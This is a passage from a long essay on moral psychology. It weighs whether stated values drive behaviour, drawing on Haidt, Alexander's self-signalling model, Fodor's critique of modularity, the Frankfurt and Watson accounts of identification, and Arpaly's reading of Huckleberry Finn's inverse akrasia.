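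These mismatches are evidence that the official purpose doesn't fully explain the behaviour, but they don't show which other motive is involved. A patient may ignore surgical statistics because they frighten her, or because she can't interpret them and trusts her doctor to. The mismatches support a hidden social motive only if the behaviour changes with the audience, for example if donors give less when nobody can find out.

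### Reasons that work on other people

People often cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's model of moral judgement in support of the press-secretary view, though the model gives reasoning a larger role than that view does. In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Haidt argues that moral reasoning usually comes after a judgement rather than causing it. The judgement comes from an intuition, a quick feeling that something is right or wrong, which the person isn't aware of having worked out. The person then looks for reasons to support it, as a lawyer does for a client. Haidt bases his argument partly on *moral dumbfounding*, in which people run out of reasons for a judgement but keep it anyway.

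Haidt's model is called *social* intuitionist because it includes the influence of other people. Suppose Ruth hears that a colleague read a private message on someone else's screen. She feels at once that this was wrong, finds reasons, and gives them to another colleague, Omar, who had thought it harmless. If she asks him to imagine his own messages to his wife on that screen, he may feel a twinge of outrage. Her argument then changes his judgement by giving him a new intuition, which Haidt calls reasoned persuasion. Omar might also change his mind just because everyone in the office disapproves. Haidt calls this social persuasion, and it needs no argument.

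Haidt also thought people could change their minds without talking to anyone. They sometimes override an intuition by logic alone, though he thought this was rare and likely only when the intuition is weak. More often, they look at a case from another side and have a second intuition that competes with the first. The man who gave up pork after one argument would fit this model if the argument made him picture a frightened pig.

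Popular versions tend to leave these routes out. Trace (2026), in *7 Ideas That Should Make You Distrust Your Own Mind*, combines Haidt's model with Trivers's theory and the press secretary, and says that facts rarely change minds because intuition has already decided. Haidt's model does make persuasion difficult, but it also explains how people manage it. If Ruth's reasons can change Omar's judgement, his can change hers, and the reasons they give to win an argument may affect how both behave, as well as justify what they already think.

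### Why a hypocrite has to keep some promises

The theories so far explain why people claim admirable values and act on selfish ones. They explain less well why people sometimes act on the admirable ones. In *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*, Alexander (2010) expands a model by Wei Dai to try to explain both. He calls the unconscious part of the mind U and the conscious part C. U controls behaviour and contains drives for sex, status and survival. C controls speech and believes that it has only admirable goals. C is therefore sincere when it tells people that it values compassion, so nobody detects a lie.

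In the simplest version, C's values would have no effect on behaviour, and Alexander points out that this couldn't last. Other people would soon notice that the person's words never matched his conduct, and nobody would make an agreement with him or keep him as a friend. C would notice too. After swearing eternal love for the twentieth time and leaving the next morning, it would have some doubt when it said the words again, and would no longer be convincing.

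So the person must sometimes do what C says he values. Alexander imagines a man in love with a woman who admires people who care about the rainforest. Whether he donates to save it depends on how much he wants to impress her, how far the gift would raise her belief that he cares, and what it costs. We can write this as a rule, in which the gift pays if

cost < B × (p₂ − p₁)

B is the value to him of being thought caring, and p₁ and p₂ are her confidence that he is caring before and after the gift. As an illustration, if B is 200 and the gift would raise her confidence from 0.30 to 0.45, it is worth 200 × 0.15 = 30 to him, so he gains by giving anything less than that. If the gift would only raise her confidence from 0.90 to 0.92, the limit would be 4. If she will never hear about the gift, this kind of signalling gives him no reason to donate.

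But people do give when nobody they want to impress will know. Alexander explains this as self-signalling, with C as the audience. If the man gives only when the woman is standing next to him, C will eventually notice and no longer be able to speak sincerely about the rainforest. Small private gifts prevent this by keeping C confident.

His best example is his own. He once saw a beggar ahead of him and crossed the street to avoid him. This seems odd, since he could have given the beggar money if he wanted to, or walked past and said no if he didn't. The model can explain it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that giving means a loss of 5, that refusing a direct request means a loss of 8 in later persuasiveness because it weakens C's belief in its own compassion, and that crossing the street means a loss of 1 in time and effort. Giving is then better than refusing once the beggar has asked,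 but crossing the street before he asks is better than either.

The same reasoning implies that U is more likely to achieve its goals if C reasons badly. Someone who says he wants to protect the rainforest and concludes that he should therefore cycle to work must either do so or become less convincing. He avoids both if the thought never occurs to him. Alexander suggests that C's reasoning gives way whenever it conflicts with a strong hunch, and that C then looks for arguments to support the hunch. A man who likes the look of a green car more than a red one will find reasons to buy the green one. Often these will be the real reasons, such as a large dent in the red car, but when the cause of his preference is less obvious, he guesses.

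On this model, akrasia happens when acting on C's values would require giving up more than the appearance of having them is worth. Ruth eats well often enough that she and her friends can believe she cares about her health, and one slice of cake doesn't threaten that belief. Alexander also accepts Ainslie's hyperbolic discounting as a separate cause of akrasia, so he could explain Thursday's slice without appealing to appearances.

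The model also gives conscious values more power than the press-secretary image suggests. C can't give orders, but U's goals depend on C staying sincere, which C will do only if behaviour somewhat matches C's claims. After Alexander thought about crossing the street, he realised how silly it was and expected not to do it again. He describes this as U grudgingly giving up a trick that C had noticed, but even on that description, conscious reflection changed what he was likely to do.

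### Frank confessions and dangerous passengers

Alexander concedes two gaps in his model. The first is that people openly criticize their own unconscious reactions, while a press secretary doesn't usually insult the president. Someone afraid of flying may say that planes are very safe and that their stupid brain panics anyway. Alexander suggests that admitting to a lack of control may be less embarrassing than appearing not to understand statistics, but he says he can't predict when people will admit to it. Without that prediction, the model fits a confession as well as an excuse, so it would also have fitted if Ruth had said "I have no self-control around cake".

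The second gap concerns fear. A passenger on a plane sees a man with a countdown timer, shouting slogans. Understanding that he is dangerous takes language and conscious reasoning, yet her racing heart and sweating palms are unconscious reactions. It is unclear how U could respond to something only C could work out. One commenter on the essay, pjeby, denied that this was a gap. He said that U responds to remembered and imagined perceptions as well as present ones, so a passenger who understands the slogans will imagine an explosion and become afraid. He added that his own work is helping people change how they feel and act by finding other ways to interpret what they imagine.

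This is a sensible answer, but it changes the model. If conscious thought can determine what a person vividly imagines, and what she imagines moves her, then conscious thought helps cause her behaviour in the ordinary way, as well as explaining it afterwards. For example, Ruth could picture waking up on Friday feeling well, and so leave the cake alone.

Other commenters doubted that consciousness is mainly for public relations. Tim Tyler argued that it contains whatever a person needs to reflect on to function. For example, someone reading a book stops noticing background noise because it would distract her, which has little to do with her reputation. He compared consciousness to a business park where the brain's public relations department has its headquarters, along with many other firms. Another commenter likewise said that public relations is one function among many.

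This seems right, and Alexander's evidence doesn't count against it. Conscious thought helps people do long division and plan a journey through an unfamiliar city, and mistakes in those tasks wouldn't help anyone's reputation. The press secretary view is more plausible if it covers only the reasoning people use to explain and justify their own conduct. Even then it has exceptions. Another commenter pointed out that people sometimes state selfish goals in public and sometimes lose friends by being too altruistic.

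One commenter also objected to the evolutionary story, arguing that a better poker face would be much easier to evolve than consciousness. That is a serious problem if consciousness evolved so that people could lie sincerely, but much less of one for Kurzban's version. Modules that talk and modules that don't could already exist for other reasons, and natural selection would only have to adjust what passes between them.

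A commenter called cousin_it proposed a testable prediction. If people pursue admirable goals to be seen pursuing them, they should follow through more when an audience will credit only the finished result than when visible effort is enough. He wasn't sure his own life fitted this. Alexander replied with an anecdote about a research institute where many people volunteered to help, but few did any work once they had a project. That fits the prediction, though volunteers also drop out because they are busy or the project turns out to be dull.

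### Who puts P and Q together?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor disputed the theory's first step in a review of Kurzban's book for the London Review of Books. He argued that modules alone can't explain how people combine their beliefs. His own earlier work had popularized the idea of modules, but he thought they handled tasks such as seeing, while thinking depended on something else.

Suppose Ruth believes that the farewell party is at three on Thursday and that her dentist expects her at the same time. If separate modules hold these beliefs and neither has access to what the other holds, she will never put the two together and notice the clash. But people usually do notice such things, especially when a lot depends on it. Fodor concludes that the mind has an *executive*, which finds separate beliefs like these and adds a belief that combines them. He thinks this also helps to explain how a finite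 head can hold an unlimited number of possible beliefs, because the executive builds complex ones from simple ones. And he argues that without it we couldn't explain why people's behaviour is coherent, or why it so often succeeds.

Fodor adds that modules don't make preferences any simpler. Kurzban had observed that what people want depends heavily on context. Someone may like wine but not at breakfast, and coffee but not while drinking tea, so a full list of their preferences would be endless. Kurzban thought modules that switch on and off would avoid this problem. Fodor replied that Kurzban would need a coffee module, a coffee-in-the-morning module and so on, one for every item on the list. This is a good objection to having a module for each preference, but not to a single appetite mechanism that takes account of the hour and what else is on the table. Such a mechanism has to combine information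 from many sources, so it can't be sealed off from the rest of the mind.

Defenders of modules say they never meant sealed units. In *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021) argue that Fodor and the evolutionary psychologists use "module" to mean different things. Fodor's modules are sealed, automatic and outside the control of a central self. Evolutionary psychologists use the word only to mean *functional specialization*, the idea that the mind has parts that do different jobs. Pietraszewski and Wertz compare the dispute to the "Who's on First?" comedy routine, in which a baseball player's name is Who, and recommend that psychologists stop using the word "module".

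They trace the confusion to mixing up different levels of description. Vanilla ice cream has a taste and contains molecules of vanillin, but nobody would look for the taste on a diagram of the molecule. Similarly, we can describe Ruth as a person who consults her memory and resists temptation, or we can describe the mechanisms whose operation amounts to this. None of the mechanisms is Ruth, but that doesn't mean she decides nothing, just as the diagram doesn't show that ice cream has no taste.

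This answers Fodor's argument as he stated it. A mechanism that joins P to Q could be one more specialized part, with wide access to the information the others hold. He could fairly call it an executive, and modularists could add it to their list of mechanisms. His argument does show that information has to come together somewhere.

But the reply weakens the press-secretary view. If modules were sealed, the ones that produce speech would probably lack information about why a person acted. Modules that merely have different jobs may share a great deal of information, as a hospital's surgeons and pharmacists do. Kurzban can still argue that some information fails to reach the modules that produce speech, but he has to show it case by case. Fodor's argument for an executive bears on claim (b), that nothing is in charge, but not on claim (c). Even if an executive made all of Ruth's decisions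 sensibly and with all the facts, she might still be wrong about its reasons when she explained them.

### Does the argument defeat itself?

Kurzban and Alexander use conscious reasoning to argue that conscious reasoning exists to persuade and has little to do with finding the truth. If they are right, readers have less reason to trust the argument. A critic can also say that anyone who accepts the view because of an argument has shown that arguments can change minds.

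The objection succeeds against the broadest version of the view, that all conscious reasoning is justification after the fact, but it does little to weaken the claim that people are unreliable about their own motives. A surveyor may deceive himself about why he left his wife and still measure a field correctly. An argument meant to persuade can also be a good one. Juries learn a good deal from lawyers who are arguing to win, because the other side gets to reply and somebody checks the evidence. Haidt's model allows for this, since in it other people's reasons can correct a judgement that a person would never have corrected alone.

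Alexander draws the line slightly differently. He thinks people reason fairly well about neutral questions and badly when someone challenges a belief they want to keep. His own question may not be neutral. Believing that most people are hypocrites is rather flattering to the person who noticed it, and a clever cynical theory can earn its author some status on an internet forum. This doesn't refute the theory, but by the theory's own standards it is a reason to examine the evidence closely.

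Some of the evidence for this view looks weaker because it relies on introspection. Alexander says that he crossed the street to protect his belief in his own compassion, but that is a conscious explanation he arrived at afterwards and published for an audience. Perhaps he crossed because beggars make him uncomfortable, or because the other pavement was in the sun. Kulkarni's report that he hadn't known about the run until he mentioned it has the same problem. If people are as bad at explaining themselves as these writers believe, their confessions can't be much better evidence than Ruth's excuse. Supporting the view requires cases in which somebody else knows the real cause because they arranged it, as researchers do in split-brain and choice-blindness experiments.

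## The view that reflective values have a special status

Suppose experiments like these showed that Ruth is nearly always wrong about why she eats cake. Her friends would stop trusting her explanations, but they could still think that her concern for her health is hers in a way that her sweet tooth isn't. She endorses the concern but only puts up with the sweet tooth. According to the privileged-reflection view, this difference gives reflective values a role or an authority that other drives lack, so that they represent the person's own position. Defenders of the view disagree about what reflection adds.

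### Desires about desires

Frankfurt's 1971 theory starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Ruth's wish for cake is a *first-order desire*, while her wish to be rid of her sweet tooth is a *second-order desire*, because its object is another desire. Frankfurt thought that other animals want things, and that some may even deliberate, but that only humans seem to want their desires to be different.

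A person with a second-order desire wants to have a certain desire, but may not want to act on it. Frankfurt imagined a doctor who treats drug addicts and would like to feel their craving himself, to understand them better. The doctor doesn't want to take the drug, and might put it out of his own reach before the craving arrives. Ruth, by contrast, wants her concern for her health to be the desire that moves her when she is offered cake. Frankfurt called a wish like hers a *second-order volition*, and he called a creature without any such wishes a *wanton*. A wanton can be clever and plan carefully to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

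Frankfurt illustrated this with three drug addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates his craving and always fights it, but never wins. The wanton addict may also feel pulled both ways, but he has no preference about the result. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. All three take the drug, so we couldn't tell them apart by what they took. But the unwilling addict has sided with one of his desires, and Frankfurt thought this is why he can sensibly complain that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. The willing addict takes it of his own free will, even though he couldn't have resisted, and he may be morally responsible for taking it.

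If Frankfurt is right, the desire a person acts on isn't always what they really want. The smoker who has failed four times to stop is an unwilling addict, and his craving, though literally his, doesn't represent him. The theory doesn't favour wholesome desires. Frankfurt allowed that someone might side with a desire on a whim, so he wasn't describing the good "true self" that psychologists have studied. Ruth's concern for her health represents her only because she has sided with it.

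Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, goes further and denies that a desire by itself gives anyone a reason to act. He imagines a father who loves his son and suddenly notices a desire to kill him. Frankfurt thinks this desire gives the father no reason at all to do it, while some philosophers would say it gives him a weak reason that stronger ones outweigh. The father only has to decide whether to accept the desire as a candidate for satisfaction or shut it out. People accept most of their desires without noticing. A desire they shut out may still overpower them, but Frankfurt compares its power to a tyrant's, because it has force without legitimate authority.

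He adds that people may shut out a desire without being aware of it, in a kind of mental immune response. Nietzsche would have welcomed this, because an unconscious process that holds down a craving looks a lot like one drive opposing another.

### Judging what is worth doing

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, thought Frankfurt had misdescribed what people do when they reflect. When Ruth sees the cake, she usually asks whether eating it is worth it, rather than which of her desires she would like to act on. To *value* something, in Watson's sense, is to judge it good, and a person who judges something good thereby wants it to some extent. But people can also want things they don't judge good at all. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet while seeing nothing good in the injury. Ruth's case is probably milder, because she thinks the cake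 is worth something but her appetite is stronger than that judgement warrants.

According to Watson, the difference lies in the source of a want, not in what is wanted. Ruth might want lunch because she is hungry, because she enjoys eating, or because she judges that she needs the nourishment. Watson's distinction contradicts the one-kind view, which allows no such difference. It also groups some high-minded feelings with the appetites. A woman whose parents taught her that divorce is wicked may recoil from it long after she has concluded that she has no reason to stay married. If so, she doesn't value staying married, however moral the feeling seems to her.

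In Watson's terms, a person's *valuational system* is the set of considerations behind their judgements about what to do, and their *motivational system* is whatever moves them to act. Ruth was akratic on Thursday if the two conflicted. They can't always conflict, because if a supposed value never moved her, that would be evidence that she didn't hold it.

Watson would judge what someone values by the ends and principles she would defend in a cool moment, free of self-deception. He admits that a desire can influence people's judgement while they feel it, so Ruth might think cake at farewells worthwhile only while there is cake in front of her. Her opinions on Wednesday and Friday would be a better guide, but that doesn't show that the cool opinion comes from a separate source. Ainslie's discount curve would produce the same pattern from just two rewards and a delay. Kurzban could add that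 Ruth may be deceiving herself on Wednesday too.

### Plans, principles and reasons

Michael Bratman's theory is about what reflection does over months and years. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers of action now widely reject the older view that an intention is a desire combined with a belief about how to satisfy it, because intentions have their own role in reasoning and long-term planning. For example, Ruth can reasonably want to be at both a farewell and the dentist's at three, but she can't sensibly plan to do both. Once she decides on the farewell, she stops weighing the question, moves the appointment and tells her colleagues she is coming.

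A policy is a plan for a type of occasion. Ruth might have a policy of exercising on Mondays, or one about her own motives, such as giving a craving for sugar no weight when she decides what to eat. Bratman thinks that policies about one's motives represent where a person stands because they organise her life. Ruth forms the policy in January, remembers it in March and relies on it in June when she plans a holiday, and these connections help make her one person over time. Ainslie's bundled choices also connect Thursday's slice to later ones, but bundling changes how much each option is worth to her, whereas a policy about her motives settles what she will count as a reason.

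Korsgaard starts from the position of someone who has to decide. Ruth can notice her craving, step back from it and ask whether to act on it. The strength of the craving doesn't settle the question, because she already knew how strong it was when she asked, so she needs a reason. Korsgaard thinks that what a person accepts as a reason depends on how she thinks of herself, for example as a friend, a nurse or simply a human being. *Agency and Normative Self-Governance* quotes her claim that people make themselves into agents by choosing on principles of practical reason, especially moral ones. So in her view, Ruth's reflection does more than support one drive against another. Without it, impulses would compete but nobody would be acting. This could be true even if Carruthers is right that the decision is never conscious.

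Akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment, is the best-known difficulty for views like this. Ruth may reach for the cake while thinking she has better reason to leave it, and reaching is still something she does, unlike hiccuping. Korsgaard can reply that the action is defective and that Ruth is not fully its author. That is plausible, but it means people can act without the backing of their own principles, so the principles are less essential to action than they first seemed.

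Frankfurt also denies that moral principles get their authority from reason. He points out that people don't react to wrongdoing as they react to a mistake in logic. In his view, nothing is important to a person unless it makes a difference to something she cares about, and people can't simply choose what they love. Children are valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and that love doesn't usually come from judging the children to be exceptionally valuable. Here Frankfurt sounds a good deal like Hume. Frankfurt thinks people accept or reject their desires by reflecting on them, but the standards they use come from attachments they needn't have reasoned their way into.

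In a 1992 paper, Velleman asked which part of a person's psychology does what we credit the person with doing. On the standard account, Ruth's desire for cake and her belief that there is cake on the plate cause an intention, and the intention moves her arm. Ruth herself does nothing. Velleman looked for something that weighs her motives and adds its own force to one side, and he proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. An ordinary desire or value couldn't play this part, because Ruth can always step back from it and review it, and whatever plays her part has to do the reviewing.

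In the earlier example, the cake is worth 60 to Ruth at the table and skipping it is worth 50. Suppose she judges that she has better reason to skip it, and her desire to act in accordance with reasons adds 15 to that option. Skipping then wins by 65 to 60. If the desire adds only 5, she eats the cake and is akratic. Either way, the strongest combination of forces wins, but Velleman counts one of the forces as Ruth's own contribution. Hornsby disagrees with him in *Agency and Alienation*. She thinks we should look for Ruth in her place in the world rather than among the workings of her mind.

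### The regress

Frankfurt's theory of 1971 faces a well-known objection, which we can set out with Ruth's desires:

1. Ruth wants cake and also wants to leave it. Neither desire speaks for her just because she has it.
2. She has a second-order desire that her wish to leave the cake should win. According to Frankfurt, this is why that wish speaks for her.
3. But the second-order desire is one more desire, and she may have others that conflict with it. Perhaps she also wants to be the easy-going sort of person who eats cake at parties.
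4. If a desire can speak for her only when a higher desire endorses it, her second-order desire needs a third-order one, which needs a fourth, and so on for ever.
5. If the series stops, it stops at a desire that no higher desire endorses. And if that desire can speak for her anyway, perhaps her craving for cake can too.

Watson asked whether someone could be a wanton about her second-order desires. He thought that bringing them into the conflict only increases the number of competing desires. *Desire's Own Reasons* poses a similar dilemma about what makes a desire a correct one to have. Either a second-order desire needs a further desire as its standard, which starts a regress, or some other feature of it is what makes a desire correct, in which case the theory should be about that feature.

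Frankfurt had foreseen the problem. He replied that someone who commits herself decisively to a desire has settled the matter at every higher level too, so no question about a third-order desire arises. Watson found this arbitrary, since it amounts to refusing to go on. Frankfurt later gave a better reply, described in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Someone who adds up a column of figures twice and gets the same answer could keep checking for ever, but it isn't arbitrary to stop once he has good reason to think that further checks would agree. Similarly, Ruth can stop once she finds no conflict and expects none. But a sum has a right answer whether or not anybody finds it, while Frankfurt denies that anything is important apart from what people care about, so it is unclear what Ruth would be checking for.

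By 2004 Frankfurt relied on *wholeheartedness*. Ruth is wholehearted if the desire that moves her is the one she wants to act on, and no desire of any higher order opposes it. This stops the regress, because the absence of opposition isn't another desire and so doesn't need endorsing. But it doesn't matter, on this account, why the opposition is absent. Frankfurt accepts that its absence could result from causes outside a person's control, or from blind chance. A man who joined a cult at eighteen and had lost every doubt by thirty may be wholehearted about obeying its leader. A defender of the one-kind view can also describe wholeheartedness as what happens when a person's drives agree.

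Other critics doubt that Frankfurt solved the problem even on his own terms. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, traces the ideas he added to stop the series and questions whether they succeed. One of these ideas was that people identify with a desire by being satisfied with it. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, argues that this fails because it still depends on the person's own attitudes to her desires.

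Watson avoids the regress because he doesn't appeal to desires about desires. Ruth's judgement that she would do better to leave the cake is about the cake, not her desires. She can question that judgement only by relying on other things she values, and she couldn't reject all her values at once, because she would have no point of view from which to reject them. This helps only if judging something good carries an authority that wanting it lacks. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, objects that Watson gives no criteria for telling which values are rational, and so only moves the regress from desires to values. According to notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Watson later admitted that people can freely do what they don't judge best. Ruth might think it better to leave a party at ten but stay dancing until two, without feeling that anything had defeated her. If staying was as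 much her own doing as leaving would have been, her judgement of what is best isn't what makes an action hers.

Bratman can also stop the series, since a policy gets its authority from its place in Ruth's life and not from a higher policy. He adds a condition much like Frankfurt's, that the policy mustn't clash with her other policies about her motives. But a foolish policy can organise a life as well as a wise one, which is a difficulty for his view. Someone who has gambled every Friday for thirty years, and budgets and books holidays around it, has a policy that organises much of their life.

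Korsgaard and Velleman look for a stopping point that nobody can question without relying on it. The blogger DRMacIver (2024), who finds much of the theory wrong, quotes Velleman's version, in which anyone who asks why she should act for reasons is already asking for a reason. This argument only works on people who ask, so Ruth doesn't contradict herself if she takes the cake without a thought. Velleman (2014) makes the bolder claim that action as such has an aim, which sets the standard for its success. If he is right, Ruth's action can fall short of that standard even if she never asks.

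Velleman's solution is hard to use against the one-kind view, because whatever plays Ruth's part in it is itself a desire. It competes with her other desires, adds its strength to some of them, and can lose. A defender of the one-kind view could accept this and say that human beings have a drive to act for reasons, along with hunger and fear. Jones's remark about the need for a logical account of oneself also suggests such a drive. The drive would be special only because of what it does, so even if all of Ruth's values were drives, as in claim (a), some could still speak for her, contrary to claim (d). But a drive to act for reasons may be easy to satisfy. If "it's a special occasion" seems to Ruth like a good enough reason, the extra 15 goes to her desire for the cake.

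So the regress refutes only the idea that a desire gains authority by having another desire above it. Frankfurt eventually relied on harmony instead, and the others never needed a hierarchy of desires. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder reject all these theories because they think these philosophers give reflection too much importance, an objection that applies whether or not the regress can be stopped.

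### A button that removes a desire

One test for a reflective value, proposed in an online discussion about conscious and unconscious goals, doesn't rely on a hierarchy of desires. The test is whether you would press a button that removed the desire. The commenter who proposed it would press the button to remove a craving for heroin, and would then consider the problem solved, but wouldn't press it to remove a desire for peace on earth, presumably because there would still be wars. Most people would probably answer the same way, though the discussion offered intuitions and not a survey.

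Watson had made much the same distinction. An unsatisfied craving is uncomfortable, which gives a person some reason to satisfy it, but a cold shower or a tranquillizer that ended the craving would do just as well. If she values something, ending the desire is no substitute for getting it. Frankfurt's description of caring also fits the test. Someone may want to flick away a crumb but not mind if the desire vanished. If she cares about something, she wants to go on wanting it and is disposed to revive the desire if it fades.

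The test doesn't separate appetites from values as neatly as the heroin example suggests. Watson points out that people would be sorry to lose their appetite for food and live on tasteless capsules. Ruth might well refuse to press a button that removed her love of cake, though she would welcome one that weakened it on weekdays. Frankfurt's willing addict wouldn't press the heroin button. So the test picks out the desires a person endorses, whatever those desires are for.

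A more serious problem is that a drive could protect itself. Suppose a drive pushes Ruth towards plans that lead to some outcome, and she can foresee what the button would do. The drive will push her away from pressing it whenever

P(outcome | she keeps the drive) > P(outcome | she removes it)

This is true of nearly any drive that can influence plans, including an addict's craving, since he is less likely to take heroin once he no longer wants it. If he presses the button anyway, that may only be because his other drives are together stronger than the craving. On this reading, a person keeps the drives that most of her other drives support, and her choice is not evidence that reflective values have special authority.

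The wish for world peace doesn't fit this explanation so well. One person's wish makes almost no difference to the chance of peace, so a drive that only protected its outcome would give her little reason to keep the wish. Yet many people would firmly refuse to press the button. They may think it is good to care about peace whether or not their caring helps, a judgement that fits Watson's theory. Or they may dislike the thought of being someone who would give up the wish, as Alexander's account of self-signalling would predict. Offering the button in private, with a guarantee that they would forget having pressed it, might show which explanation is right. But no such button exists, so we can only ask people what they would do, and the press-secretary view gives a reason to distrust their answers.

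The same discussion included the example of a button that would put a cookie straight into a dieter's stomach. Someone who struggles to resist a cookie on a plate would probably feel no urge to press it, but a child who wants to be an astronaut would happily press a button that made him one. This suggests that a craving may push a person only when certain sights and smells are present, while a value guides them towards an outcome from many starting points. The difference is real but could be one of degree, since in shard theory a drive's triggers can widen as a person learns.

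### Values that depend on one another

Another way to set values apart from urges is to show that values depend on one another through reasons. De Font-Reaulx (2025) describes them this way in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, a paper on how an AI system could learn what people want, including wants they have never had a chance to show. He has never met French president Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that this person would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He can infer this because a scorpion threatens other things the cousin presumably values, such as health.

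His formula for the value of an outcome is:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

V(o) is the total value of the outcome o to a person, and r(o) is the value o has for her in itself. Each Impact term is the difference o makes to the expected value of some further outcome. His example is Miriam, who values a flu vaccination only because it makes flu less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that having flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it is worth 0, and that her chance of catching it is 10 per cent without the vaccine and 4 per cent with it. Vaccination is then worth (−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10), or 6. If she learns that the vaccine doesn't work, the value of vaccination to her falls to 0.

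If Miriam's desires were instead a set of unrelated drives, her wish for a vaccination would give us no evidence about whether she wanted to avoid flu, and we would have to discover each drive separately by watching her. She would also want the vaccine just as much after learning that it was useless. Some desires are like this. A man with a phobia of needles doesn't lose it on hearing that they are harmless, and the aversion to divorce in Watson's example remains after every reason for it is gone. How much a desire changes with a person's beliefs is therefore a useful sign of how closely it depends on her other desires.

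But the connections that de Font-Reaulx describes link means to ends, and appetites have such connections too. If Ruth wants cake, we can infer that she wants the bakery to be open. He quotes Hume's example of a man who exercises to keep his health, wants health because sickness is painful, and can give no reason for hating pain. Hume plainly saw no conflict between such chains and his view that only passions move people. The argument counts against the view that drives are unrelated to one another, but Hume, Ainslie and the shard theorists don't hold that view.

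The remaining disagreement is between two pictures of reason that Watson contrasts. On Hume's picture, reason works from whatever initial values a person happens to have. On Plato's, which Watson roughly accepts, reason also sets the initial values. In the formula, Hume's kind of reasoning can change the Impact terms but never r(o), so the case for Plato's picture would be much stronger if thinking could change r(o). The man who gave up pork after one good argument may be an example of such a change. If he had always hated suffering and only learned that pigs can suffer, the argument changed an Impact term. But if he had never minded what happened to animals until the argument made him mind, it seems to have changed what he valued for its own sake, and Hume would have to find an older passion that explains the change.

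## Views that accept the drives but reject the press secretary

Most people would respect the man who thought about pigs and gave up pork. But people can also think carefully and reach a terrible conclusion, and then the best thing about them may be that they fail to act on it. Philosophers usually illustrate this with Huckleberry Finn. His case is a problem for the view that people's reflective values represent who they are, and nearly as much of a problem for the view that people explain themselves in order to flatter themselves.

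### A good boy with a bad conscience

Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is set on the Mississippi in the 1830s or 1840s. Huck, a boy of thirteen or fourteen, is travelling by raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Like everyone he grew up with, Huck believes that helping Jim means stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson, and his conscience torments him. He looks for an excuse to let Jim go, finds none, and sets off in a canoe to turn him in. Two armed slave hunters stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them, can't get the words out, and says the man is white. Afterwards he decides he was too weak to do right.

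Huck acts against his own best judgement, but that judgement is wrong. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999) call this *inverse akrasia* in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self*. By Watson's test, Huck values Miss Watson's property rights and merely has an urge to protect Jim. By Frankfurt's, he has sided with his conscience, so he resembles the unwilling addict, overpowered by a desire he disowns. On either account he deserves little credit for saving Jim, but Arpaly and Schroeder think he deserves a good deal.

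Doing right against one's judgement doesn't always earn credit. Donald Davidson described a man who decides not to brush his teeth and then brushes them anyway, and nobody would praise him for it. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, proposes that people deserve praise for a right act if they did it for the reasons that make it right. Kant's grocer, who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty brings in customers, fails this test. So does Ron, an extremist Arpaly invents, who would like to kill Tamara but believes that killing a fellow Jew is wrong, though killing in general isn't. Ron obeys his conscience and is right that he shouldn't kill Tamara, but her being Jewish isn't what makes killing her wrong. Acting on conscience is therefore not enough for praise, and Arpaly thinks Huck shows that it isn't necessary either.

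Whether Huck deserves credit depends on what stopped him from turning Jim in. He would deserve none if it was a reflex, like the fondness people feel for animals with big eyes. Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, took it to be sympathy, which overcame the bad morality Huck had learned. Arpaly suggests it was something closer to thought. On the raft, Huck keeps meeting evidence that Jim is a person like himself, since they share a language, superstitions and much of their ignorance. He never reflects on this evidence, but he begins to act on it, and surprises himself by apologising to Jim. When the slave hunters question him, he is responding to the fact that Jim is a person, without knowing that this is his reason or that it is a good one.

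Ruth could be in a similar position. Suppose she decides that her diet comes before office parties, and then takes a slice of cake at the next farewell party because the woman who baked it looks close to tears. She goes home thinking she has no willpower. In Arpaly's view, she may have responded to a better reason than any she considered when she made that decision.

Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that no single part of a person, such as reason or the highest-order desires, represents the whole person. An act expresses Huck to the extent that the beliefs and desires behind it are deeply held and fit with his other beliefs and desires. So they accept claim (d), that stated values have no special claim to be what a person really wants, but they don't assume that a person really wants whatever drive wins. The smoker's craving has won four times, but it may still represent him poorly because it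 conflicts with so much else that he cares about. They also accept the part of (b) that denies that reason is in charge. Their account doesn't need (a), and it fits poorly with the idea that drives simply push, because Huck's reluctance is sensitive to what Jim is like.

As for (c), Huck does give a false explanation of his own conduct, but he gives it only to himself, and it accuses him of cowardice. A press secretary would give the public a more flattering explanation. Huck's case raises the same problem for Alexander's model as the nervous flyer's, because the model couldn't predict when people will confess to weakness.

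Huck's behaviour later in the novel is less admirable. Jim is held prisoner in a cabin on a plantation, and Huck resolves to free him even if he goes to hell for it. Freeing him would be easy, but Tom Sawyer wants an escape like the ones in romantic novels. For three weeks, the boys fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders, and they hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, which badly damages his teeth. Huck is delighted with how well the candlestick worked. Clarke (2020) argues in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* that a boy who had come to see Jim as a person wouldn't treat him like this. He also points out that Huck's sympathies had never been reliable. When Jim spoke of getting his children out of slavery, Huck felt sorry for the man who owned them.

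Arpaly can protect her view of praise by replying that her claim is about anyone with the motives she describes, whether or not Twain gave them to Huck. But Clarke also concludes that unreflective decency can be real and still need reflection to make it dependable, which is harder to set aside. After lying to the slave hunters, Huck decides to give up moral deliberation and do "whichever come handiest at the time". He then treats Jim kindly when they are together on the raft, but joins in torturing him when Tom is there. Huck already disapproved of selling slaves away from their families. If he had asked himself why, he might have reached a principle that still protected Jim after Tom arrived.

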